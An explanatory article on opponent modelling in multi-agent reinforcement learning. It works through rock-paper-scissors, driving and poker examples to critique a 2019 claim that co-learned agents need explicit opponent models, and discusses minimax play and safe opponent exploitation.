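# Opponent modelling in multi-agent learning: implicit models and adaptation to changing opponents

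## What are co-learning and opponent modelling?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs that choose actions) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Co-learning means training an agent at the same time as the agents it meets, so that each improves against the others as they currently play. Opponent modelling means building into an agent some prediction about another agent, such as its next action, its goal, or what kind of player it is. The term comes from early work on competitive games such as chess, according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), and many researchers kept it when they turned to other settings. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses "opponent" for any other agent, hostile or friendly. "Partner" is the more natural word when agents share a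 reward.

In co-learning, an agent that has only met the players it trained with may have learned to respond only to them. Whether this happens, and whether an opponent model would fix it, depends on what the agent has learned and where it stores that knowledge.

### Agents, rewards and games

At each step, an agent receives an observation of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how good that action was in that situation. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of chess. When a new episode begins, the environment resets and the agent usually clears its internal state.

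Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

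With more than one agent, the environment becomes a game. In *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019) write this game as the tuple $\langle S, A_1, \ldots, A_n, T, R_1, \ldots, R_n, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of possible states, and $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted. $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, which also depends on every agent's action.

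That last dependence is where the trouble starts. Murphy writes out the world as a single agent meets it, with everybody else's behaviour folded in:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents and $\pi_j$ for the policy of agent $j$. The rules of the game, $T$, never change, but $T_i$ changes if any opponent changes its policy, so agent $i$ in effect faces a different environment. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Because of it, there is generally no single best policy, only a best response, the policy that earns the most reward against given opponents.

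Games differ in how the agents' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a shared-reward game every agent receives the same reward. All other games are mixed. Drivers, for example, compete for road space, but none of them wants a crash. Whatever the reward structure, the other agents can also differ in who supplies them. Zhou and colleagues call an agent internal if the designer controls it at test time and external if someone else provides it. Human searchers working with a rescue robot are external, even though they share its goal completely.

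Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show most of what follows. Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If one player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $\theta_r, \theta_p, \theta_s$ and the other with $\theta'_r, \theta'_p, \theta'_s$, the first player's average reward per round is

$$\theta_r(\theta'_s - \theta'_p) + \theta_p(\theta'_r - \theta'_s) + \theta_s(\theta'_p - \theta'_r).$$

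A player who throws rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each averages 0 against any opponent. This is safe but misses opportunities to score more. For example, always throwing paper averages 0.25 a round against someone who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

### Three training schemes

In independent learning, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats all the others as part of the environment. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, write the update as $\theta^i_{k+1} = \theta^i_k + \alpha \nabla_{\theta^i} J^i(\pi)$, where $\theta^i$ are agent $i$'s weights, $\alpha$ is the step size and $J^i$ is its expected return given everyone's policies. The agent adjusts its weights to increase its own expected return, without accounting for the others adjusting theirs.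 Its expected return can therefore fall even when its own policy hasn't changed, and the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning no longer hold. Algorithms that learn from stored experience have the further problem that they train on moves by opponents that have since changed.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. In Murphy's chess example, the state lists the player's own pieces first and the opponent's second, so swapping the two lists lets one network play both colours. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through self-play. In zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, self-play can provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In other games it may cycle instead, and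 the resulting policies can be easy to exploit.

Centralised training with decentralised execution lets the learning algorithm use information that the agents will not have when they act. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes methods of this type as the most common in multi-agent reinforcement learning. In *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the extra information can include the other agents' policies, their network parameters or a joint estimate of value. A typical design has an actor for each agent, which serves as its policy, and a critic, which is a second network that estimates expected return. The critic's input can include every agent's observations and actions, while each actor gets only its own observations. The critic is not used after training, so what it captured about the other agents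 is retained only to the extent that it shaped the actors' weights.

These schemes are all forms of co-learning. They differ in how much information passes between the learners, but in each one the agent trains against opponents produced by the same training run.

### Explicit and implicit models, weights and memory

Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the interaction history as input and outputs a prediction of some property of that agent. An opponent model is explicit when a person can read its output as such a prediction. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) gives a recent example, in which two agents that can see only a short distance compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. One agent has a network that takes in its recent observations and outputs a heatmap showing the probability that the rival is heading to each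 cell. Once the rival reaches a piece of food, that location becomes the training label for the steps that led up to it. The network that chooses moves takes the heatmap as input, along with the map of walls and food. A person can also compare the heatmap with where the rival actually went.

An implicit model doesn't output a prediction of what the opponent will do. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that maximises its own reward without having to identify the opponent's strategy. If the agent does well, its policy must somehow fit the opponent. Some designs fall in between. Murphy describes a network that compresses the history into a short vector, learns that vector by predicting the other agents' actions from it, and passes it to the policy. This model counts as explicit because its predictions are readable, although the policy uses the vector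 rather than the predictions.

The second distinction concerns where an agent's knowledge of its opponent is stored, and the dispute over co-learning depends on it. If an agent trains at rock-paper-scissors against a player who always throws rock, it learns to throw paper. Its weights then hold knowledge of the opponent, in a sense, but that knowledge is fixed once training stops and is right only while the opponent keeps throwing rock.

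Memory behaves differently. Zhou and colleagues write down a tiny agent that keeps a tally of the opponent's throws,

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t,$$

where $x_t$ marks the latest throw and $\lambda$ is a decay factor (1 for a plain count, less than 1 to favour recent throws). The agent finds the largest entry in the tally and throws whatever beats it. Nothing in this rule ever changes. The tally does, every round, and the behaviour changes with it. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, can learn to do something similar. Lin and colleagues point out that this use of history remains even when the whole state of the game is in view, because the other players' policies are not part of the state.

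Whether a model is explicit or implicit is independent of whether it is held in memory or in the weights, and this has caused some confusion. The tally is explicit because its largest entry is a readable guess at the next throw, and it is held in memory. A recurrent network that learned the same trick from reward alone would also hold its model in memory, but that model would be implicit. Zhou and colleagues count both as explicit modelling because the agent works out its opponent during the episode. They trained such a recurrent network, and it adapted very well. So their claim that implicit models adapt poorly makes sense only for knowledge frozen in the weights.

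### Three ways an opponent can change

Suppose an agent trains on 100-round episodes of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always throws rock. A new player who always throws scissors may then replace that opponent between episodes. Or the opponent may switch during an episode, throwing rock for 50 rounds and then scissors for 50. Or it may learn from the agent, watching its replies until it can predict them. The table gives the total score of four simple policies. The two policies that use a tally start each episode with an empty one and guess rock when entries tie.

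| Policy | Replaced by a scissors player | Switches after round 50 | Has learned the agent's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper (fixed in the weights) | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Plain tally, $\lambda = 1$ | +98 | 0 | −100 |
| Decaying tally, $\lambda = 0.9$ | +98 | +86 | −100 |
| Uniformly random (average) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacement is easy for anything with a memory. Either tally loses one round, notices the scissors and wins the other 99. The switch is harder, because the evidence the agent has collected is now misleading. With 50 rocks on the books, the plain tally goes on throwing paper to the end of the episode and gives back everything it won. The decaying tally loses seven rounds before it turns. (An agent that failed to clear its memory between episodes would face every replacement as if it were a switch.)

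Keeping a better tally doesn't help against an opponent that learns. The agent uses a fixed rule to choose its reply from the opponent's past throws, so an opponent that has worked out the rule can keep the same tally, predict the reply and beat it every time. The agent now has to account for how its own play affects what the opponent does next. Only the random policy can avoid being exploited this way, but on average it wins nothing.

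The distinctions in the table are less sharp in practice. Albrecht and Stone warn that the meaning of "change" varies across the literature. An opponent can react without changing its strategy. For example, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues classify tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's previous move in the prisoner's dilemma, as a stationary strategy. They also distinguish slow adaptation, where the policy can shift only by a small bounded amount from one round to the next, from abrupt adaptation, which has no such bound. They sort algorithms into five classes by how they handle change, from those that ignore it to those that reason about an opponent that is also reasoning about them.

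### The 2019 claim

Zhou and colleagues argue that co-learning leaves an agent with only an implicit model of its opponent, and that such an agent adapts poorly when the opponent changes. They therefore conclude that an agent that will meet external players needs an opponent model, whether or not it shares those players' rewards.

That combines several claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Finding out what co-learning leaves behind requires looking inside the networks, and the answer may differ between policies with and without memory, since a designer can co-train either kind. How much worse the agent does with unfamiliar players has to be measured separately for each kind of change. Zhou and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one on rock-paper-scissors and one on a simulated two-lane road. They varied the opponent from episode to episode in both, and left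 opponents that adapt to the agent for future work.

The strongest part of the claim is that an explicit opponent model is necessary, or "indispensable" in the original wording. Beating a memoryless policy trained against a single opponent is weak evidence for this. An agent with an explicit model would have to beat a policy that has memory and has trained against a wide variety of players. The part of the claim about rewards also requires results from games in which players share the reward, which they did in neither experiment.

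## Is an opponent model needed when rewards are shared?

Zhou and colleagues never tested a game with shared rewards, so their claim about such games rests on an argument. That argument depends on who controls the agents and little on their goals. If it holds, a rescue robot must model the people working beside it for the same reason that a self-driving car must model the drivers around it. The best-known objection comes from zero-sum games, where a player can protect itself without knowing anything about its opponent.

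### Teams with one designer, and outsiders

Zhou and colleagues point out that a team is in effect a single agent if all its members belong to one designer and see the full state of the environment. This agent's action is the joint action, the list of what every member does at a given step, and its task is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem in reinforcement learning. Every such problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises. The designer can find that policy and give each member a copy. At every step, each member works out the joint action and carries out its own part, without needing to remember anything, send messages or guess what its teammates will do.

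In a sense, though, every member of this team has a perfect model of the others. Its copy of the policy specifies their actions as well as its own, and stays correct as long as the designer controls them all. Identical copies also let the members coordinate when several options are equally good. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor could pass by both keeping left or both keeping right, and they choose the same side because they run the same policy.

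Large teams can't do this in practice. Ten robots with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions in every state. The designer may have to let each member act on local observations instead, and then memory can help even inside the team. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, three agents start at the left end of three lanes and a target appears at the right end of one of them. Only the middle agent can see which lane has the target. Moving uses fuel, so sending all three is wasteful. The middle agent signals with its first two moves: right then left for the top lane, right twice for its own lane, and right then a pause for the bottom lane. The others need memory to read a signal spread over two steps. They don't need to work out what kind of agent is signalling, because the designer fixed the meaning of each signal beforehand.

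If someone else supplies the middle agent, it may use a different code or none at all, and a step back may mean only that it hesitated. Even a full view of the environment doesn't reveal this external agent's policy, because the policy is not part of the state. Zhou and colleagues treat the remaining internal agents as one and ask how that combined agent should act. The combined agent's reward depends partly on what the external agent does, so its best action will usually depend on the external agent's policy. The evidence about that policy is in the external agent's past behaviour, so an agent that remembers this behaviour can earn more reward than one that reacts only to the present state.

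Zhou and colleagues extend the conclusion to every reward structure because these steps do not involve the external agent's own reward. However, their introduction calls memory "helpful" when external agents are present. The steps support "helpful" but not "indispensable", because the best action usually, but not always, depends on the other agent's policy.

### The value of knowing the type

The exceptions have an exact description. Let $\theta$ be the opponent's type, a label for the policy it follows, and let $u(a,\theta)$ be the agent's expected reward for action $a$ against that type. An agent that knows the type can pick the best action each time. An agent that knows only how common the types are has to pick one action for all of them. The knowledge is worth the difference:

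$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\max_a u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[u(a,\theta)\right]$$

Decision theorists call this the value of perfect information. It can't be negative, since an informed agent can ignore what it knows. It is zero exactly when one action is best against every type the agent might meet. For a longer task, $a$ can stand for a memoryless policy instead of a single move.

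Suppose two partners choose left or right at the same moment, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Half of all partners play left 90% of the time, and the other half play right 90% of the time. An agent that always plays left matches 90% of the time with left-leaning partners and 10% of the time with right-leaning ones, so it earns 0.5 on average. Always playing right, or any mixture of the two, earns the same. An agent that knows its partner's habit can earn 0.9, so this knowledge raises both players' average reward by 0.4 a round, even though they already share the same goal. Knowing only that the partner wants to match doesn't help, because left and right would serve that goal equally well.

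In other shared-reward tasks, knowing how the partner will behave doesn't help. Suppose two robots clean separate rooms, and each receives the total number of rooms cleaned as its reward. Then one robot's reward is its own contribution plus its partner's, $u(a,\theta) = f(a) + g(\theta)$, and the action that maximises $f$ is best whatever the partner does. Whether an agent needs a model therefore depends on whether the partner's behaviour changes which action is best, not on whether the reward is shared.

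The formula gives an upper limit, because a real agent has to learn its partner's type by watching. In the matching game, this takes little time. If the agent guesses in the first round and then copies whichever side its partner has chosen more often, it earns 0.5 on average in the first round, 0.82 in the second and third, and 0.88 in the fourth. Over ten rounds it averages 0.84. A high value of information is therefore a reason to track the partner in some way, but it doesn't justify a separate modelling network, since a simple tally is enough here.

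### Four kinds of driver

Zhou and colleagues' driving experiment fits this formula closely. The agent follows another car along a two-lane road 30 squares long, starting ten squares behind. At each step a car can move forward one square, change lane or stay put. The agent loses 1 point per time step and 30 per crash. The lead driver belongs to one of four types, each with fixed probabilities for its moves.

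Zhou, Asher and their co-authors wrote three policies for the agent by hand. The greedy policy always tries to overtake, and the conservative policy always stays behind. The adaptive policy estimates the lead driver's type from its moves so far, then overtakes passive drivers and stays behind aggressive ones. The last three columns of the table give the agent's reward under each policy.

| Lead driver | Forward | Lane change | Stay | Greedy | Conservative | Adaptive |
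|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive-fast | 90% | 10% | 0% | −29.0 | −29.0 | −29.0 |
| Passive-slow | 20% | 10% | 70% | −33.4 | −94.3 | −33.3 |
| Aggressive-fast | 30% | 70% | 0% | −660.3 | −70.1 | −70.9 |
| Aggressive-slow | 20% | 70% | 10% | −237.3 | −94.5 | −95.3 |
| Equal mixture | | | | −227.5 | −71.1 | −57.3 |

The agent can tell passive drivers from aggressive ones quickly. Before it has seen any moves, the two are equally likely. Aggressive drivers change lane on 70% of steps and passive drivers on 10%, so after a single lane change Bayes' rule gives

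$$P(\text{aggressive} \mid \text{lane change}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.875.$$

A second lane change in a row raises this to 98%. Since the lead car starts ten squares ahead, the agent can watch about ten or more moves before it has to decide whether to pass, without any extra penalty.

Against the mixture, the adaptive policy scores −57.3, the conservative policy −71.1 and the greedy policy −227.5. The greedy policy is a poor baseline because its −660.3 against aggressive-fast drivers implies around twenty crashes in one trip, so the simulated cars evidently keep driving after a collision. The conservative policy is a better baseline, and almost all of the adaptive policy's gain over it comes from passive-slow drivers, whom the agent can safely overtake. The two policies tie against passive-fast drivers, and the adaptive policy does very slightly worse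 against aggressive drivers. If one driver in twenty were passive-slow instead of one in four, the adaptive policy's advantage would shrink from about 14 points to between 2 and 3.

An agent that knew the driver's type from the start, but had only the greedy and conservative policies to choose from, would average −56.8 over the four types. The adaptive policy nearly matches this. But the formula compares an informed agent with the best possible fixed policy, and there is no reason to think either hand-written policy is the best. A trained policy without memory might have found positions from which it could overtake safely even if the lead car swerved. The experiment therefore probably overstates the value of modelling the driver.

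It also leaves the question of shared rewards open. The lead drivers have no rewards. They draw their moves from fixed probabilities, so giving them the same reward as the agent wouldn't change any number in the table. To that extent, the result carries over to partners. But a person who wanted the agent to get through quickly might pull over, and the experiment has no driver like that.

### Playing safe without a model

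A player who throws rock, paper and scissors at random has no opponent model, and nobody can beat that player on average. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, extended this idea to games with many states. Littman proposed to judge a policy by its reward against whichever opponent is hardest on it. By this minimax standard, the value of a state $s$ is

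$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o),$$

where $Q(s,a,o)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$, the opponent takes action $o$, and play continues optimally from there. The agent chooses its probabilities $\pi(a)$ on the assumption that the opponent's action will be the worst one for it. In rock-paper-scissors the solution is one third each, with a value of 0. Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, learns $Q$ by trial and error. Its table has an entry for every opponent action, but the agent never estimates how likely those actions are.

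Self-play can provide the same kind of safety. MacQueen (2023) notes in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* that self-play carries a guarantee if it reaches a Nash equilibrium in a two-player constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. A clever defender can block a predictable attacker indefinitely, so a good attacker has to randomise. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which settles on a single action in each state and ignores what the opponent did. In each pair, one policy trained against a player moving at random and the other against another learner using the same algorithm. Littman then froze all four policies and trained a challenger to beat each one.

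| Learning rule | Trained against | Games finished against random player | Won against random player | Won against hand-built player | Won against challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 6,500 | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q learner | 7,200 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 11,300 | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learner | 8,600 | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

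Neither Q-learning policy scored a goal against its challenger. The minimax-Q policies still won over a third of their games, and Littman expected them to break even with longer training. The disadvantage of playing safe is clearest against the random player. Of the two policies that had each trained against that player for a million steps, the Q-learning policy won about 11,200 games in 100,000 steps of testing and the minimax-Q policy about 6,450. The minimax-Q policy won over 40% fewer games because it guarded against a threat that the random player didn't pose. Against the hand-built player, the self-trained Q-learner won 76.3% of its games, but this was largely luck, since it had happened to learn a defence that suited that one opponent.

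An agent that only has to avoid losing a two-player zero-sum game therefore doesn't need an opponent model. Zhou and colleagues cite Littman's minimax algorithm but argue that minimax play can't take advantage of an opponent's weaknesses. Littman had already seen a danger in trying to do so, because a devious opponent can lead an adaptive agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it. Critics later asked why an agent shouldn't keep learning. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman accepts that continual learning has its place but still thinks it reasonable to want a robust policy that needs no further learning.

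### Exploiting weak opponents at limited risk

Suppose an opponent throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Against this opponent, paper wins half the time and loses a fifth of the time, for an average payoff of 0.3. An agent that plays paper with probability $p$, and otherwise picks uniformly at random, gains an average of $0.3p$ a round. If the opponent throws only scissors, either because the agent's estimate was wrong or because the opponent has adapted, the agent loses an average of $p$ a round. This worst-case loss, measured relative to the value of the game, is the policy's exploitability.

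Both the gain and the risk grow in proportion to $p$, so the size of the move towards paper doesn't affect whether it is worthwhile. If the opponent either matches the estimate or throws only scissors, the agent should move towards paper only when it is more than 77% sure of its estimate. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, describe the same dilemma in larger games, where equilibrium play is too conservative against weak opponents and a best response to an estimated model is vulnerable to errors in the estimate. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) suggest keeping a probability distribution over the opponent's possible strategies instead of a single best guess, because the guess is very unlikely to be exactly right.

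Another approach limits the loss. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if it can fall short of a safe value by at most ε, and they adjust ε during play. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, the proof that this is safe in the long run covers only infinitely repeated games. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to exploit opponents in a match of fixed length without risking the value of the game in expectation. Jeary and Turrini report that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

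The method relies on what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts. An opponent gives a gift when it plays a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's. The agent keeps a running total of what such mistakes have earned it. In a game where both players see every move, the total can follow the rule

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, o_t) - v,$$

where $u(\sigma_t, o_t)$ is the expected reward of the agent's strategy against the action it has just seen and $v$ is the value of the game. The agent starts with $k = 0$ and plays an equilibrium strategy. Once $k$ is at least as large as the exploitability of the best response to its opponent model, it may play that best response, since the worst that can happen on average is that it hands back what it has already received.

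Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth throw, a pebble, that loses to everything. The uniform strategy earns 1 when the opponent throws a pebble, so $k$ rises from 0 to 1, and the agent can then throw paper for one round without risking an overall loss in expectation. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, uniform play is the only equilibrium and every throw averages exactly 0 against it, so $k$ stays at 0. By this standard, the agent may therefore never exploit an opponent in the ordinary game, even one who has only ever thrown rock.

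Poker can allow a better trade-off between gain and exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, study Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two betting rounds. Their agent solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the agent's model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays freely, rather than simply mixing equilibrium play with a best response. Against one badly flawed opponent, setting $p = 0.5$ captured 46% of the gain from a full best response with 6% of the best response's exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, the same method would gain nothing against the rock-heavy player above, because the free half of that player's throws could cancel the bias exactly, leaving the agent with uniform play.

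Li and Huang's agent computes the most that any opponent could win against a new strategy before using it, and discards the strategy if that exceeds a set limit. The check doesn't use the opponent model, so an error in the model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its possible expected loss above the limit. Every strategy stayed within the limit over 36,000 audited hands. An agent that used the same estimates but simply mixed in a best response had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for the checked strategy. The guarantee is looser than Ganzfried and Sandholm's because the agent's expected loss can be as high as the limit on every hand. The check also requires searching the entire game tree, which is impractical in large games. In a bigger version of Leduc, the agent often had too little evidence in short matches to confirm any weakness.

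Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, and no one can compute an exact equilibrium for it. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety relative to the worst case of the agent's existing strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a similar relaxation because strategies for complex games may be exploitable anyway.

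The gain from exploitation depends heavily on the opponent. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a network to predict and exploit opponents in Leduc poker, then compared it with equilibrium play against twelve opponents not seen in training. It gained 0.106 big blinds per hand on average (the big blind is a standard betting unit). Most of that came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Its average gain against the other eleven was 0.04. It did worse than equilibrium play against four of the twelve, each the milder version of its type, and it also lost a little against an equilibrium player.

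### Worst-case play with a partner

These guarantees all apply to zero-sum games, where one side's loss is the other's gain. Littman acknowledged that this simplification makes it impossible to consider cooperation. In these games, the opponent that harms the agent most is also the one that plays best for itself, so it makes sense to prepare for it. When rewards are shared, a partner that plays well helps the agent as much as possible, and only a partner working against its own interests would do the most harm.

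Minimax play still guards against the saboteur. In the matching game, it chooses left or right at random, which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. That is no better than a fixed choice earns with the average partner, and well below the 0.9 available to an agent that knows its partner. With ten options instead of two, the guarantee falls to 0.1.

Minimax planning can also rule out cooperation altogether. Suppose a rescue robot can either help a searcher lift a beam or sweep the floor alone. Lifting earns the team 10 if the searcher lifts too and nothing otherwise, while sweeping always earns 1. Under the minimax policy, the robot always sweeps, whoever the searcher is. But lifting earns more on average whenever the searcher is more than 10% likely to join in, and with a searcher who joins in 90% of the time, it earns an average of 9.

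Even after solving a game with shared rewards, an agent may still need to know something about its partner to choose between equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can guarantee itself the value of the game by playing its strategy from any equilibrium. In the matching game, both playing left and both playing right are equilibria, but the players earn nothing if they follow different ones. Littman's retrospective questions more broadly whether games that are not zero-sum "can be meaningfully solved" at all.

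The case for a model is therefore stronger with partners than with rivals in one respect, because with partners the agent has no comparably good fallback. But a partner can also make the model unnecessary. If the partner in the matching game copies the agent's last move, the agent can play left forever and match in every round after the first. Only one of them needs to adapt. If both adapt in the same way, they may never match. For example, if each copies the other's last move and they start on different sides, they swap sides every round.

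A partner with the same goal can also announce what it is going to do, and has every reason to be truthful. Zhou and colleagues rule this out by assuming no communication channel between internal and external agents. Lin and colleagues go beyond announcements and let agents read each other's policies. Because neural network weights are of little use for this, each policy is written as source code, and a large language model reads the partner's code and writes code in response. The method solved several matching-type games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. The agent still depends on knowledge of its partner, but gets it from the code instead of inferring it from the partner's behaviour.

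## Why does co-learning leave only an implicit model?

Agents that can't read each other's policies have to learn about each other by playing. In co-learning, they do most of this learning before deployment, and what they retain afterwards depends on how training changes their policies.

Zhou and colleagues analyse policy-gradient methods. The agent plays a batch of games, estimates how a small change to each weight would affect its return, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that raises it. The opponent influences this estimate only through its moves in those games, and the update does not store those moves separately. The agent retains what it learned about the opponent only as a slight change in its own behaviour.

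A policy without memory can't revise this knowledge once training ends. A policy with memory can, but it learns to do so only if training rewards it. A co-learner typically faces a single version of its opponent in each batch of games. That version has the same habits in every game, so the agent can build its response into its weights and gains little from inferring those habits again from the history. The opponent changes during training, but usually slowly enough for weight updates to keep up.

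### Two learners chasing each other

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where a memoryless policy is just three probabilities. With $\theta$ for player A's probabilities and $\theta'$ for player B's, A's average reward is $\theta_r(\theta'_s - \theta'_p) + \theta_p(\theta'_r - \theta'_s) + \theta_s(\theta'_p - \theta'_r)$, and B's is the negative of this. Differentiating each player's reward by its own probabilities gives the two gradients:

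$$g_A = (\theta'_s - \theta'_p,\; \theta'_r - \theta'_s,\; \theta'_p - \theta'_r), \qquad g_B = (\theta_s - \theta_p,\; \theta_r - \theta_s,\; \theta_p - \theta_r).$$

Each entry is the average payoff of one throw against the other player's current mix. For example, rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its entry for A is $\theta'_s - \theta'_p$. The entries sum to zero, so the probabilities still add up to one after a step along the gradient.

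Suppose A starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), B starts at one third each, and both take steps of size 0.1. Every throw averages 0 against B, so $g_A$ is zero and A stays where it is. B faces an opponent that favours rock, and its gradient is (−0.1, 0.3, −0.2), which moves it towards paper. On the next step A's gradient is (−0.05, 0.01, 0.04). A moves away from rock and mostly towards scissors, which beats the paper that B has begun to favour. Continuing the calculation gives this:

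| Step | A: rock, paper, scissors | B: rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.323, 0.363, 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.495, 0.301, 0.204 | 0.313, 0.393, 0.293 |
| 9 | 0.339, 0.332, 0.329 | 0.267, 0.531, 0.201 |
| 18 | 0.116, 0.377, 0.507 | 0.329, 0.346, 0.325 |
| 37 | 0.621, 0.276, 0.103 | 0.327, 0.352, 0.321 |

By step 9, B throws paper more than half the time. By step 18, A has shifted towards scissors in response, but B is almost back to playing each move a third of the time. After about 37 steps, A favours rock again, more strongly than at the start. The players never settle, and their combined distance from an equal mix of the three moves grows by about 1.5% a step until one of the probabilities reaches zero.

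A's preference for scissors at step 18 is a kind of knowledge about B, because it reflects B's recent tendency to play paper. But it is already out of date, and A has no record it could use to work out what B is doing now.

One way to stop the oscillation is Win or Learn Fast, which has an agent take small learning steps when winning and large ones when losing. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, recount that a simple hill-climbing learner fails to converge in rock-paper-scissors but reaches the Nash equilibrium once it adopts this rule. The equilibrium policy plays each move one third of the time and contains no knowledge of any opponent, so the stable policy is harder to exploit but no better at adapting.

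### What a tally adds

Now suppose that each episode brings a new opponent, drawn uniformly from all possible mixes of the three throws. Any fixed policy then earns an average reward of exactly 0. The reward formula is linear in the opponent's probabilities, and each probability averages one third across these opponents, so the positive and negative terms cancel. Zhou and colleagues use this result to show that A's policy would average 0 at any point in its oscillation, but the result applies to every memoryless policy, however it was trained.

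An agent with memory can do better because its throws can depend on which opponent it has drawn. Zhou and colleagues' tally strategy counts the opponent's throws and plays whatever beats the most frequent one. Once the counts are reliable, it earns an average of 5/12 (about 0.417) per round across all opponents.

They call the rule "statistically optimal", which isn't quite right. Against an opponent with probabilities (0.4, 0.25, 0.35), the rule picks paper to beat rock and earns 0.05 a round. Throwing rock would earn 0.10, because this opponent throws scissors often and paper seldom. A better rule uses the counts $h_r, h_p, h_s$ to score all three throws,

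$$(h_s - h_p,\; h_r - h_s,\; h_p - h_r),$$

and plays the one with the highest score. With reliable counts it earns 4/9, or about 0.444 a round. The two rules disagree about one opponent in six.

These scores are the gradient $g_A$ with counts in place of probabilities. The co-learner and the tally agent therefore get the same information from the opponent's throws, but the co-learner uses it during training to adjust its weights, while the tally agent uses it during play to choose its next throw.

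### The missing comparison

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn such a rule. They used policy gradient to train a gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent network, against opponents newly drawn each episode. Within hundreds of episodes it earned as much as the hand-written tally. A memoryless policy trained by co-learning failed to learn against the changing opponents.

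The successful network had memory and had trained on varied opponents, while the failing policy had neither advantage. Either difference could explain the result. Setting out the four combinations shows what the experiment can and can't establish:

| | Trained by co-learning | Trained on varied opponents |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Memory | Not tested | About as good as the tally |

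Both entries in the top row follow from the symmetry argument without an experiment. No memoryless policy could have succeeded at this task, so the co-learned policy's failure is not evidence against co-learning. Such evidence would have to come from a co-trained network with memory, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test. They cite a 2019 study by Lowe, Foerster and colleagues as confirmation, but that study examined whether agents act on each other's messages.

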